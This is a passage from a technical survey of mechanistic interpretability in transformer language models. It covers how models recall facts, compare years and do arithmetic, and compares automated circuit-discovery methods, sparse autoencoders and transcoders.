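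However, the tracing doesn't locate a fact in a single layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the procedure on newer models and explains that restoring one MLP or attention layer has little effect. Like Meng and colleagues, it therefore restores several neighbouring layers at once.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J pick out the one property that a prompt calls for. Given "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the model has to produce "Apple" and not some other fact about Beats Music. They found that the models do this in three steps.

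| Step | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early MLP layers add many properties of the subject at its last token | Zero the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers there | Related words fall by about 88% in GPT-2 XL |
| Attention brings the relation ("is owned by") to the last token | Stop the last token from attending to words outside the subject | Probability of the answer falls by 35–45% |
| Attention in higher layers extracts the answer from the subject | Stop the last token from attending to the subject | Probability of the answer falls by up to 60% |

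In the first test, they read the stream at the subject's last token with the logit lens and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of tokens that appeared in the passages rose to nearly half in the upper layers. Zeroing attention layers instead of MLP layers reduced this share by less than 30%.

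In GPT-2 XL, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. At the subject's token, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the attention heads were selecting it from many candidates rather than passing on the strongest one.

Some of these heads also seem to store facts as well as move them. Geva and colleagues passed the subject's token embeddings through the heads' OV circuits. Among cases where attention extracted the right answer, they found a head that mapped the subject to that answer in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J.

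### What has changed in the account of recall

The balance between MLP and attention layers varies by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT-style models but found that facts in Qwen-based models depend more on attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found a smaller difference between families. All four of its models had the early MLP site at the subject's last token and the late attention site. Qwen and its descendant Dream also had an additional, weaker contribution from early attention.

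Two of the four, Dream and LLaDA, are diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in any order and can use text on both sides. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the first attention layer in LLaDA-8B assembles the information that the early MLP layers use to look up a fact. The same division of labour therefore appears in models that don't write from left to right.

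The model can also add facts at other positions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes factual recall as the sum of several mechanisms. According to a summary of this and related work in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026), when the relation comes after the subject, later layers can also add knowledge at the relation's words and at the last token.

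Hochman and colleagues tested which layers have to process the subject in prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", using 2,000 prompts for each of two models. They froze the subject's vectors after successively higher layers and noted the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". On average, this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

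They then searched for a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be dropped. Only the layers on the path processed the vectors for "Angela Merkel", while the layers between them received vectors for another person, such as Bill Gates. The paths averaged about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, not counting the embedding. About 33% of Llama's paths and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. When they also allowed higher layers in the search, they found a different working path for about 80% of the facts in each model.

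This is strong evidence against the idea that a single layer holds a given fact. It is weaker evidence about MLP layers specifically, because Hochman and colleagues included or skipped whole blocks, attention and MLP layers together. They also acknowledge that a path that works under intervention may not be used in an ordinary run.

The final vector at the subject also isn't always enough. When Hochman and colleagues kept that vector for the later layers but replaced everything before it, Llama failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56%. Later words must therefore sometimes draw on the subject while the model is still processing it, which doesn't fit a strict sequence of enrichment followed by extraction.

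### Choosing a later year

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small assigns more probability to endings above 32 than to the rest. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien subtracted the total probability of the other years from that of the later years, and the difference averaged 81.7%. They used only years that the tokenizer splits into two tokens, as it splits 1732 into "17" and "32".

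The behaviour was traced by path patching, using an altered sentence with "01" in place of the year's last two digits. A component that received this sentence would favour any year after 01, including many that are too early. Patching the direct paths to the logits showed that the last four MLP layers, 8 to 11, contributed most, along with head 9.1.

These MLP layers work at the last token and have no direct access to the start year, so attention has to move it there. Hanna and colleagues patched the paths into the MLP layers and found that layer 9 depends on head 9.1, and layer 8 on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11, though the figures label two of these heads differently. The heads attend from the last token to "32". Their output, multiplied by the unembedding, favours "32" over every other token, so they carry the start year itself and not the years after it.

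The same reading of the MLP outputs shows where the comparison happens. The last two columns show how much performance dropped when the researchers patched a layer's direct path to the logits or its paths through later MLP layers.

| MLP layer | End years it favours | Loss, direct path | Loss, through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no general preference for later years | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | all later years | 28% | 32% |
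| 10 | all later years | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | roughly the next 50 years | – | none possible |

When only the circuit received the real sentence and everything else received the "01" sentence, the probability difference was 72.7%, close to the full model's. When the inputs were swapped, it was −36.6%. The circuit's heads and MLP layers are therefore both nearly sufficient and necessary for the task.

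No single neuron can make the comparison. A neuron's activation only scales its output direction, so the neuron favours and disfavours the same end years in the same proportions whatever the start year. Many neurons together can do it, as an invented design shows. Let there be a neuron for each of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. Each is active if the start year is at least its number, and then lowers the logits of all end years up to that number by 1. For 1732, the neurons for 10, 20 and 30 are active:

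| End year | 05 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The cutoff is slightly off, since 31 and 32 also escape, and more neurons would sharpen it. Hanna and colleagues saw something similar in layer 10. Most of its 3,072 neurons hardly mattered, and the ten most important produced a rough version of greater-than that improved as the researchers added more neurons. The actual neurons have less regular patterns than the invented ones.

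It is unclear whether this mechanism does arithmetic or works as a lookup table. The vectors for the years are arranged in order, which would help with numerical comparison. But erasing the year information that a linear probe could read from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%. The circuit also works on prices, but it wrongly favours later years when the prompt is "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

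*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) examined DistilGPT-2, a shallower model trained to imitate GPT-2. DistilGPT-2 lost the name circuit entirely but kept 87.7% of greater-than performance, even though it doesn't have layers 9 to 11 or their heads. This fits the idea that the comparison depends mainly on MLP layers, but the support is weak because the study's list of greater-than heads differs from Hanna and colleagues'.

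### Adding on a circle

In at least one case, researchers have written the computation as a formula. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

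Addition modulo 113 is like moving a hand around a dial with 113 marks. The embedding represents each number $a$ by its position on several such dials:

$$\big(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

On dial $k$, increasing $a$ by 1 moves the hand $k$ marks. To add $b$, the model has to turn the hand by a further angle $w_k b$. The formula for this follows from multiplying two complex numbers of length 1, which adds their angles. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$,

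$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) + i\sin(\alpha+\beta) = (\cos\alpha + i\sin\alpha)(\cos\beta + i\sin\beta)$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side and using $i^2 = -1$ gives

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The model now has to turn this position into a logit for every possible answer $c$. Applying the first identity to $w_k(a+b)$ and $-w_k c$ gives

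$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) = \cos\big(w_k(a+b)\big)\cos(w_k c) + \sin\big(w_k(a+b)\big)\sin(w_k c)$$

For a given $c$, the factors $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants, so the output weights can store them. The left-hand side reaches its maximum of 1 only when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, which is when $c$ is the right answer.

With a single dial, the right answer would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers. The model uses five dials, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On dial 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one mark short of a full turn of 113. On the other four dials, the same answer scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If the dials are weighted equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

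The attention layer brings information about the two numbers together at the "=" sign, and the attention and MLP layers together compute the products in the trigonometric identities. Two of the four attention heads compute approximate products themselves, because their attention weights depend on the numbers and multiply values that also depend on them. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely follow a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with the values given by the formulas, the loss rose by only 3%.

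The output confirms this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Few circuits have been explained this completely, but this one is in a small model trained for a single task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that other such models learn an alternative called "pizza" instead of this "clock" algorithm, or run several algorithms in parallel.

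### Two accounts of addition in language models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, answer prompts such as "226 - 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token. A probe could read the answer at that position only from layer 16 onwards, and in those layers the circuit consists entirely of MLPs. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour.

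These neurons follow simple rules. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work independently and each contributes only a little to the right answer. For example, if three hypothetical neurons favoured results from 150 to 180, results from 140 to 160, and results ending in 8, only 158 would satisfy all three rules.

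To test the account, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, a larger drop than on other problems, though the remaining rules still supported the answer. When the model made mistakes, it still had relevant neurons, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) adds that disabling arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unharmed.

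Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a single method instead. In three mid-sized models, they found that a number's vector lies on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

$$a \;\mapsto\; C\,\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_2},\ \dots\Big)^{\top}$$

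Here $C$ is a matrix and each $T$ is the period of one circle. The numbers 8 and 18 share a position on a circle of period 10 but differ in the linear part of the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$, much like the clock algorithm, and then convert that helix into logits. They used such helices to model the outputs of important heads and MLP layers, as well as the inputs to individual neurons, and checked the result by intervening.

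The two accounts are largely compatible, because a neuron that responds to a wave can look like a rule. Suppose a neuron's activation is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi(a+b-8)}{10} - 0.9\Big)$$

The neuron's activation is 0.1 when the sum ends in 8. For a neighbouring digit, the cosine is only 0.81, so the activation is zero. Researchers could describe this neuron as detecting sums that end in 8 or as reading a circle of period 10. With a much longer period, the neuron would detect a range of sums.

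Later evidence supports this reading. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of a Llama model, about 0.2% of the layer, which fall into groups by the period of their response. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 only from 94.6% to 86.4%, while setting just the 28 to zero reduced it to 24.1%. The model also uses such neurons to calculate with months and weekdays, so it apparently adds in base 10 first instead of moving around a circle of 12 months or 7 days.

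Researchers still disagree about whether these neurons carry out one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of the mechanism, and some of the neurons they studied fail to respond to problems that fit the neuron's rule, whereas an exact wave would respond to all of them. Their account also covers all four arithmetic operations, while the case for the helix is strongest for addition and subtraction. For now, the helix better describes how the models represent numbers, and the heuristics better describe the uneven way individual neurons turn those numbers into an answer.

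Errors may help to distinguish the helix from the bag of heuristics. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises studies in which accuracy depended on how closely the answer's representation followed the expected waves. In additions of around ten digits, mistakes tended to be off by one, as if noise had pushed a carry across the boundary between two digits. It also reports that models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number is a single token. As first described, for numbers of up to three digits, neither account explains how a model carries between digits in longer sums.

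## Finding circuits automatically

Researchers found the circuits for names, labels and later years largely by hand, deciding after each patching experiment what to test next. Testing every connection, or edge, this way is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and each one takes at least one run of the model per prompt, so testing them all on 200 prompts takes about 6.5 million runs. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter code model, has 3.9 million edges.

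### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the manual procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole model $M$ as the candidate circuit $H$ and works from the output back to the embedding:

1. Take the next component and one of the edges that enter it.
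2. Replace what the edge carries with the matching activation from a corrupted prompt, which gives a smaller candidate, $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Run the model and drop the edge for good if $D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,H) < \tau$.
4. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the model's, and is zero if they are identical. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold leaves fewer edges.

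On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the circuit that researchers had found by hand. On the name task, it took eight minutes to find nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. That run treated each head as a single unit, and some larger runs took several hours. ACDC found the negative name movers only with a much lower threshold, which left 443 edges and added many heads that the earlier study had not identified.

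ACDC tests edges one at a time, so it can miss one input of an OR gate. In a toy model with such a gate, it kept only the second of the two heads it tested.

### Estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate based on gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which a measure $L$, such as the logit difference, changes with a small change in some activation. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated effect of patching is

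$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to $v$'s input on the clean prompt. Two ordinary runs provide all the outputs, and one backward pass, the calculation also used in training, provides all the gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) then keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign.

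EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, although its estimates of patching effects were poor. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were typically about twice as large.

The estimate assumes that $L$ changes linearly. Suppose an edge supplies the whole input $z$ of one neuron, and $L$ is the neuron's output. With GELU, the output is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the input is −1 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, patching raises the output from −0.16 to 1.95, a change of 2.11. But the slope at −1 is −0.083, so EAP predicts a change of 3 × −0.083, or −0.25, which has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

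Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repaired this by averaging gradients along the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. With $e$ and $e'$ as the embeddings of the two prompts, the EAP-IG score (IG stands for integrated gradients) is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_v L\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{n}(e - e')\Big)$$

They used five steps. If the neuron's input moves evenly from 2 to −1, the five slopes average 0.58 and the estimate is 1.75, much closer to 2.11. Averaging also allows KL divergence as the measure, which EAP can't use because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean prompt, so every gradient is zero.

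On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges. EAP scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer too low, and many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges. EAP-IG avoided this problem. But on the name task, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when they used logit difference, while circuits built from real patching scores soon passed 80%.

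Relevance patching keeps EAP's formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back to its inputs. The backward pass treats attention weights, normalisation scales and the factor $\Phi(z)$ in GELU as constants. In the example, the slope becomes $\Phi(-1)$, or 0.159, and the estimate becomes 0.48. This has the right sign but is still much too small.

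Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared estimates from relevance patching and ordinary attribution patching with the results of real patching on 100 pairs of name prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, the estimates' correlation with the real results was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. Relevance patching needs one backward pass, while EAP-IG needs one for each step.

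### Learning which edges to keep

All these scores treat edges separately and so miss effects that depend on several edges together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead trained a selection of edges as a whole. They left the model's weights unchanged and gave each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a number $w_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. With $y_j$ as the output of $j$ in the current run and $\tilde y_j$ as its output on the corrupted prompt, component $i$ receives

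$$\sum_j \big(w_{ji}\,y_j + (1-w_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big)$$

Training adjusts all the numbers together to keep the predictions close to the original model's, while a penalty pushes most of the numbers towards 0. Rounding them to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit. The program has to store every component's output separately instead of adding it to one residual stream, which takes a lot of memory.

The table compares circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small after each method had removed about 96.6% of the edges.

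| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | – | – |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than that. The comparison somewhat favours edge pruning, because edge pruning trains directly on this measure and EAP cannot use it. The comparison also leaves out EAP-IG.

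Bhaskar and colleagues then used 32 GPUs to apply edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B on the task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". With three worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the whole model. With an instruction instead of examples, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25%, compared with 82%. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism in both cases. An automatic search replaces the patching experiments, but researchers still have to interpret the circuits it finds, and they don't yet know what most of these edges do.

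### Grading a search without knowing the answer

Early comparisons treated circuits found by hand as the correct answers. One common score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, so 0.5 is chance. On the name task, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence but only 0.589 with logit difference. However, it is doubtful that the reference circuit for this task is correct edge by edge. Wang and colleagues described it mainly in terms of heads, so Conmy and colleagues had to fill in many of its 1,041 edges by connecting whole groups of heads to each other.

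A circuit can also resemble the reference without working. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuit for naming a capital's country with its circuit for naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other gems". The category circuit achieved 61% of the capital circuit's performance on the capital task, but the capital circuit achieved only 20% of the category circuit's performance on the category task. The overlap in components is the same in both directions, so we can't use it to predict which circuit will work on the other task.

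Another approach is to build a model whose circuit is known. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short readable program into transformer weights. Bhaskar and colleagues exactly recovered the circuits of two such models, one that reverses a list and one that calculates the proportion of x's in the input so far. ACDC also recovered both when it replaced activations with zeros, but it scored only 0.20 on the list model when it replaced them with activations from other inputs.

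Compiled weights don't look much like trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits. On these, ACDC did much better than an older method that learns masks over components, and about as well as EAP-IG. Each model runs only one algorithm, whereas many tasks in a language model share the same components.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common benchmark with four models of 0.1 to 8 billion parameters, plus one trained to contain a known name circuit. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Let $F(\varnothing)$ be the logit difference when every edge carries corrupted activations, and $C_k$ the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the edges. The benchmark uses

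$$f(C) = \frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures any departure from the model's behaviour, so lower is better. A circuit that leaves out the negative heads and reaches $f = 1.4$ improves the CPR but is 0.4 away from CMD's ideal of 1. Circuits with more than half the edges cover half the range of each integral, though they are far too large to be useful explanations.

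Attribution and mask-learning methods did best on MIB. In a competition on the benchmark later that year, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions improved results further (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses the older algorithms ACDC, EAP-IG and edge pruning. Methods with good benchmark scores don't necessarily find the same circuits. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components.

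### Search with guarantees

Every test so far uses a limited number of prompts, and a circuit that matches the model on those may fail on slightly different inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verifiers, programs that prove a property for every point in a region. They joined the model to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input, and had the verifier check that

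$$\lVert C(x) - M(x)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region}$$

A second guarantee is that the circuit stays close to the model when the activations of the removed parts are replaced with any values those parts could take on inputs from a given region.

They also distinguished four meanings of "minimal". Their example has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts:

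$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is 1". The model combines all six parts with $\oplus$. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it also always outputs $x_2$.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | $v_1, v_6$ |
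| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

In the second row, removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves a faithful circuit, but a search that removes one part at a time would never find it. A single greedy pass like ACDC's guarantees only quasi-minimality. For a graph with 32,491 edges, such a pass takes 32,491 checks, while a binary search can reach quasi-minimality in about 15. Guaranteeing local minimality takes repeated passes, which require about a billion checks in the worst case.

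In this example, adding $v_2$ to $v_1$ changes the output, so adding parts can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. If that never happened, every locally minimal circuit would also be subset-minimal. In language models, adding heads that work against the right answer could similarly make a faithful circuit unfaithful.

Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on image classifiers, where tiny changes to the input broke circuits found by ordinary sampling. Applying the guarantees to language models would require verifiers that can handle much larger networks. The choice of region is also less clear for text, because most points between two token embeddings don't correspond to any token.

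### Ranking parts without corrupted prompts

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts, to avoid depending on the choice of corrupted prompt. For each prompt, it averages the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights over several rewordings, which cancels some of the effect of the wording. Within each layer, it finds the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of these averaged gradients across prompts. A head or MLP matrix ranks high if it accounts for a large share of those directions and the layer's gradients are similar from prompt to prompt.

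On twelve tasks in two small models, the rankings were about as good as or better than those from EAP and its variants. For the name task, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit. The method analyzes only a head's value and output weights, so it doesn't directly measure the computation that determines the head's attention pattern. Zhang and colleagues still needed activations from corrupted prompts to evaluate the rankings.

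*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) first ranks heads by an estimate of how many different directions each head's output takes across a batch of texts, summed over snapshots from training. A head that always writes nearly the same vector scores low. This ranking requires neither corrupted prompts nor gradients. The method then selects the ranked heads that have a chosen attention pattern, such as that of an induction head. Finally, it removes the selected heads and compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

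Xu found groups of three to six induction heads in every model tested, the largest with 7 billion parameters. But in models with about a billion active parameters, the first step mostly picked out general-purpose heads in the first two layers, so finding the circuit depended mostly on the attention-pattern step. Those models also scored only 1–5% on the induction test when intact, so their scores had little room to fall.

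### Circuits for a single prompt

A circuit for a task describes an average over many prompts, but explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires a circuit for one prompt. Attribution graphs provide this using a second trained network, while *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) searches the original model directly.

Standard methods do badly at finding a circuit for a single prompt. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG recovered about 65% of performance on the name task when it used the whole dataset, but less than 50% on average when it built a separate circuit for each prompt. On astronomy questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, it needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to do better than randomly chosen edges. Averaging over a dataset removes much of the noise in gradients, which isn't possible with only one prompt.

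The usual faithfulness score $f$ also becomes unstable. On one marketing question, the corrupted prompt barely changed the model's preference for the right answer, so the denominator was tiny and one circuit scored about 2.2. Wu and Barez therefore use

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\big(|1 - f(C)|,\, 1\big)$$

which stays between 0 and 1 and gives that circuit a score of 0.

When the search failed on a prompt, it often succeeded on a paraphrase, and the resulting circuit worked on the original prompt too. The method therefore tries many candidate circuits and keeps the most faithful one. On MMLU questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour on average. Such a circuit still has about 5,000 edges for one answer, and picking the best of many candidates can favour a circuit that matches the output by luck.

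## Heads, neurons or features as the parts of a circuit

A circuit of whole heads and MLP layers has few parts, but each part can do many things. One MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so finding that the layer contributes to an answer reveals little about what it computes. The heads that Luger and colleagues examined also did different things in different texts. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller parts, but they disagree about whether to use the model's own neurons or features that a second network extracts.

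### More features than dimensions

The neuron is the obvious smaller part because it has a fixed input pattern and a fixed output direction. But many neurons appear to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. According to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), the most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

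The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The model stores the active features by adding their vectors, and a later layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction.

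| Active features | Sum | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is active, setting negative readings to zero recovers it exactly. Two active features each appear at half strength, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once. This is plausible for text because most topics are absent from any one sentence. If the two coordinates are neurons, the first responds to all three features and the second to two, so both are polysemantic.

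Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a model has only two features, with perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The features don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. A neuron may also look polysemantic because it represents a single concept that people don't recognise as one.

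### Sparse autoencoders and feature circuits

If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to find the feature directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions $v_i$ and rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \epsilon(x)$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the remaining error. Training minimises the squared size of the error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty keeps most activations at zero. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would find the three directions instead of the two axes.

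In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, using a separate one for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input vector had entries, but the errors still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. They then treated every feature and every error term as a node in the model's graph, used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of patching each node, and kept the nodes and edges with large effects.

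They tested this on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. They counted only nodes from layer 2 upwards, because earlier ones mostly handle specific words. Removing a few features from the intact model destroyed its performance, while doing the same with neurons required removing hundreds.

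Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Leaving out the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model.

They also labelled the parts of one circuit by hand. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs directly. In a second pathway, features that detect the boundaries of the clause "that the managers like" help carry this information to the end of the clause. The labelled circuit, with 86 nodes, is small enough to read but recovers only 21% of the model's performance, so it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

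### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders describe a model's activations but not the computations that produce them. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. This makes it hard to trace how an MLP layer turns one set of features into another.

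A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP layer. It reads the layer's input and learns to predict its output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i$$

The sum over features has the same form as the sum over neurons, but with more units, few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own input weights and output vector, so the direct connection between features in two layers is a virtual weight, as it is between neurons.

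Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic paper, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder. A feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell}\ \sum_i f_i^{\,\ell'}\, v_i^{\,\ell' \to \ell}$$

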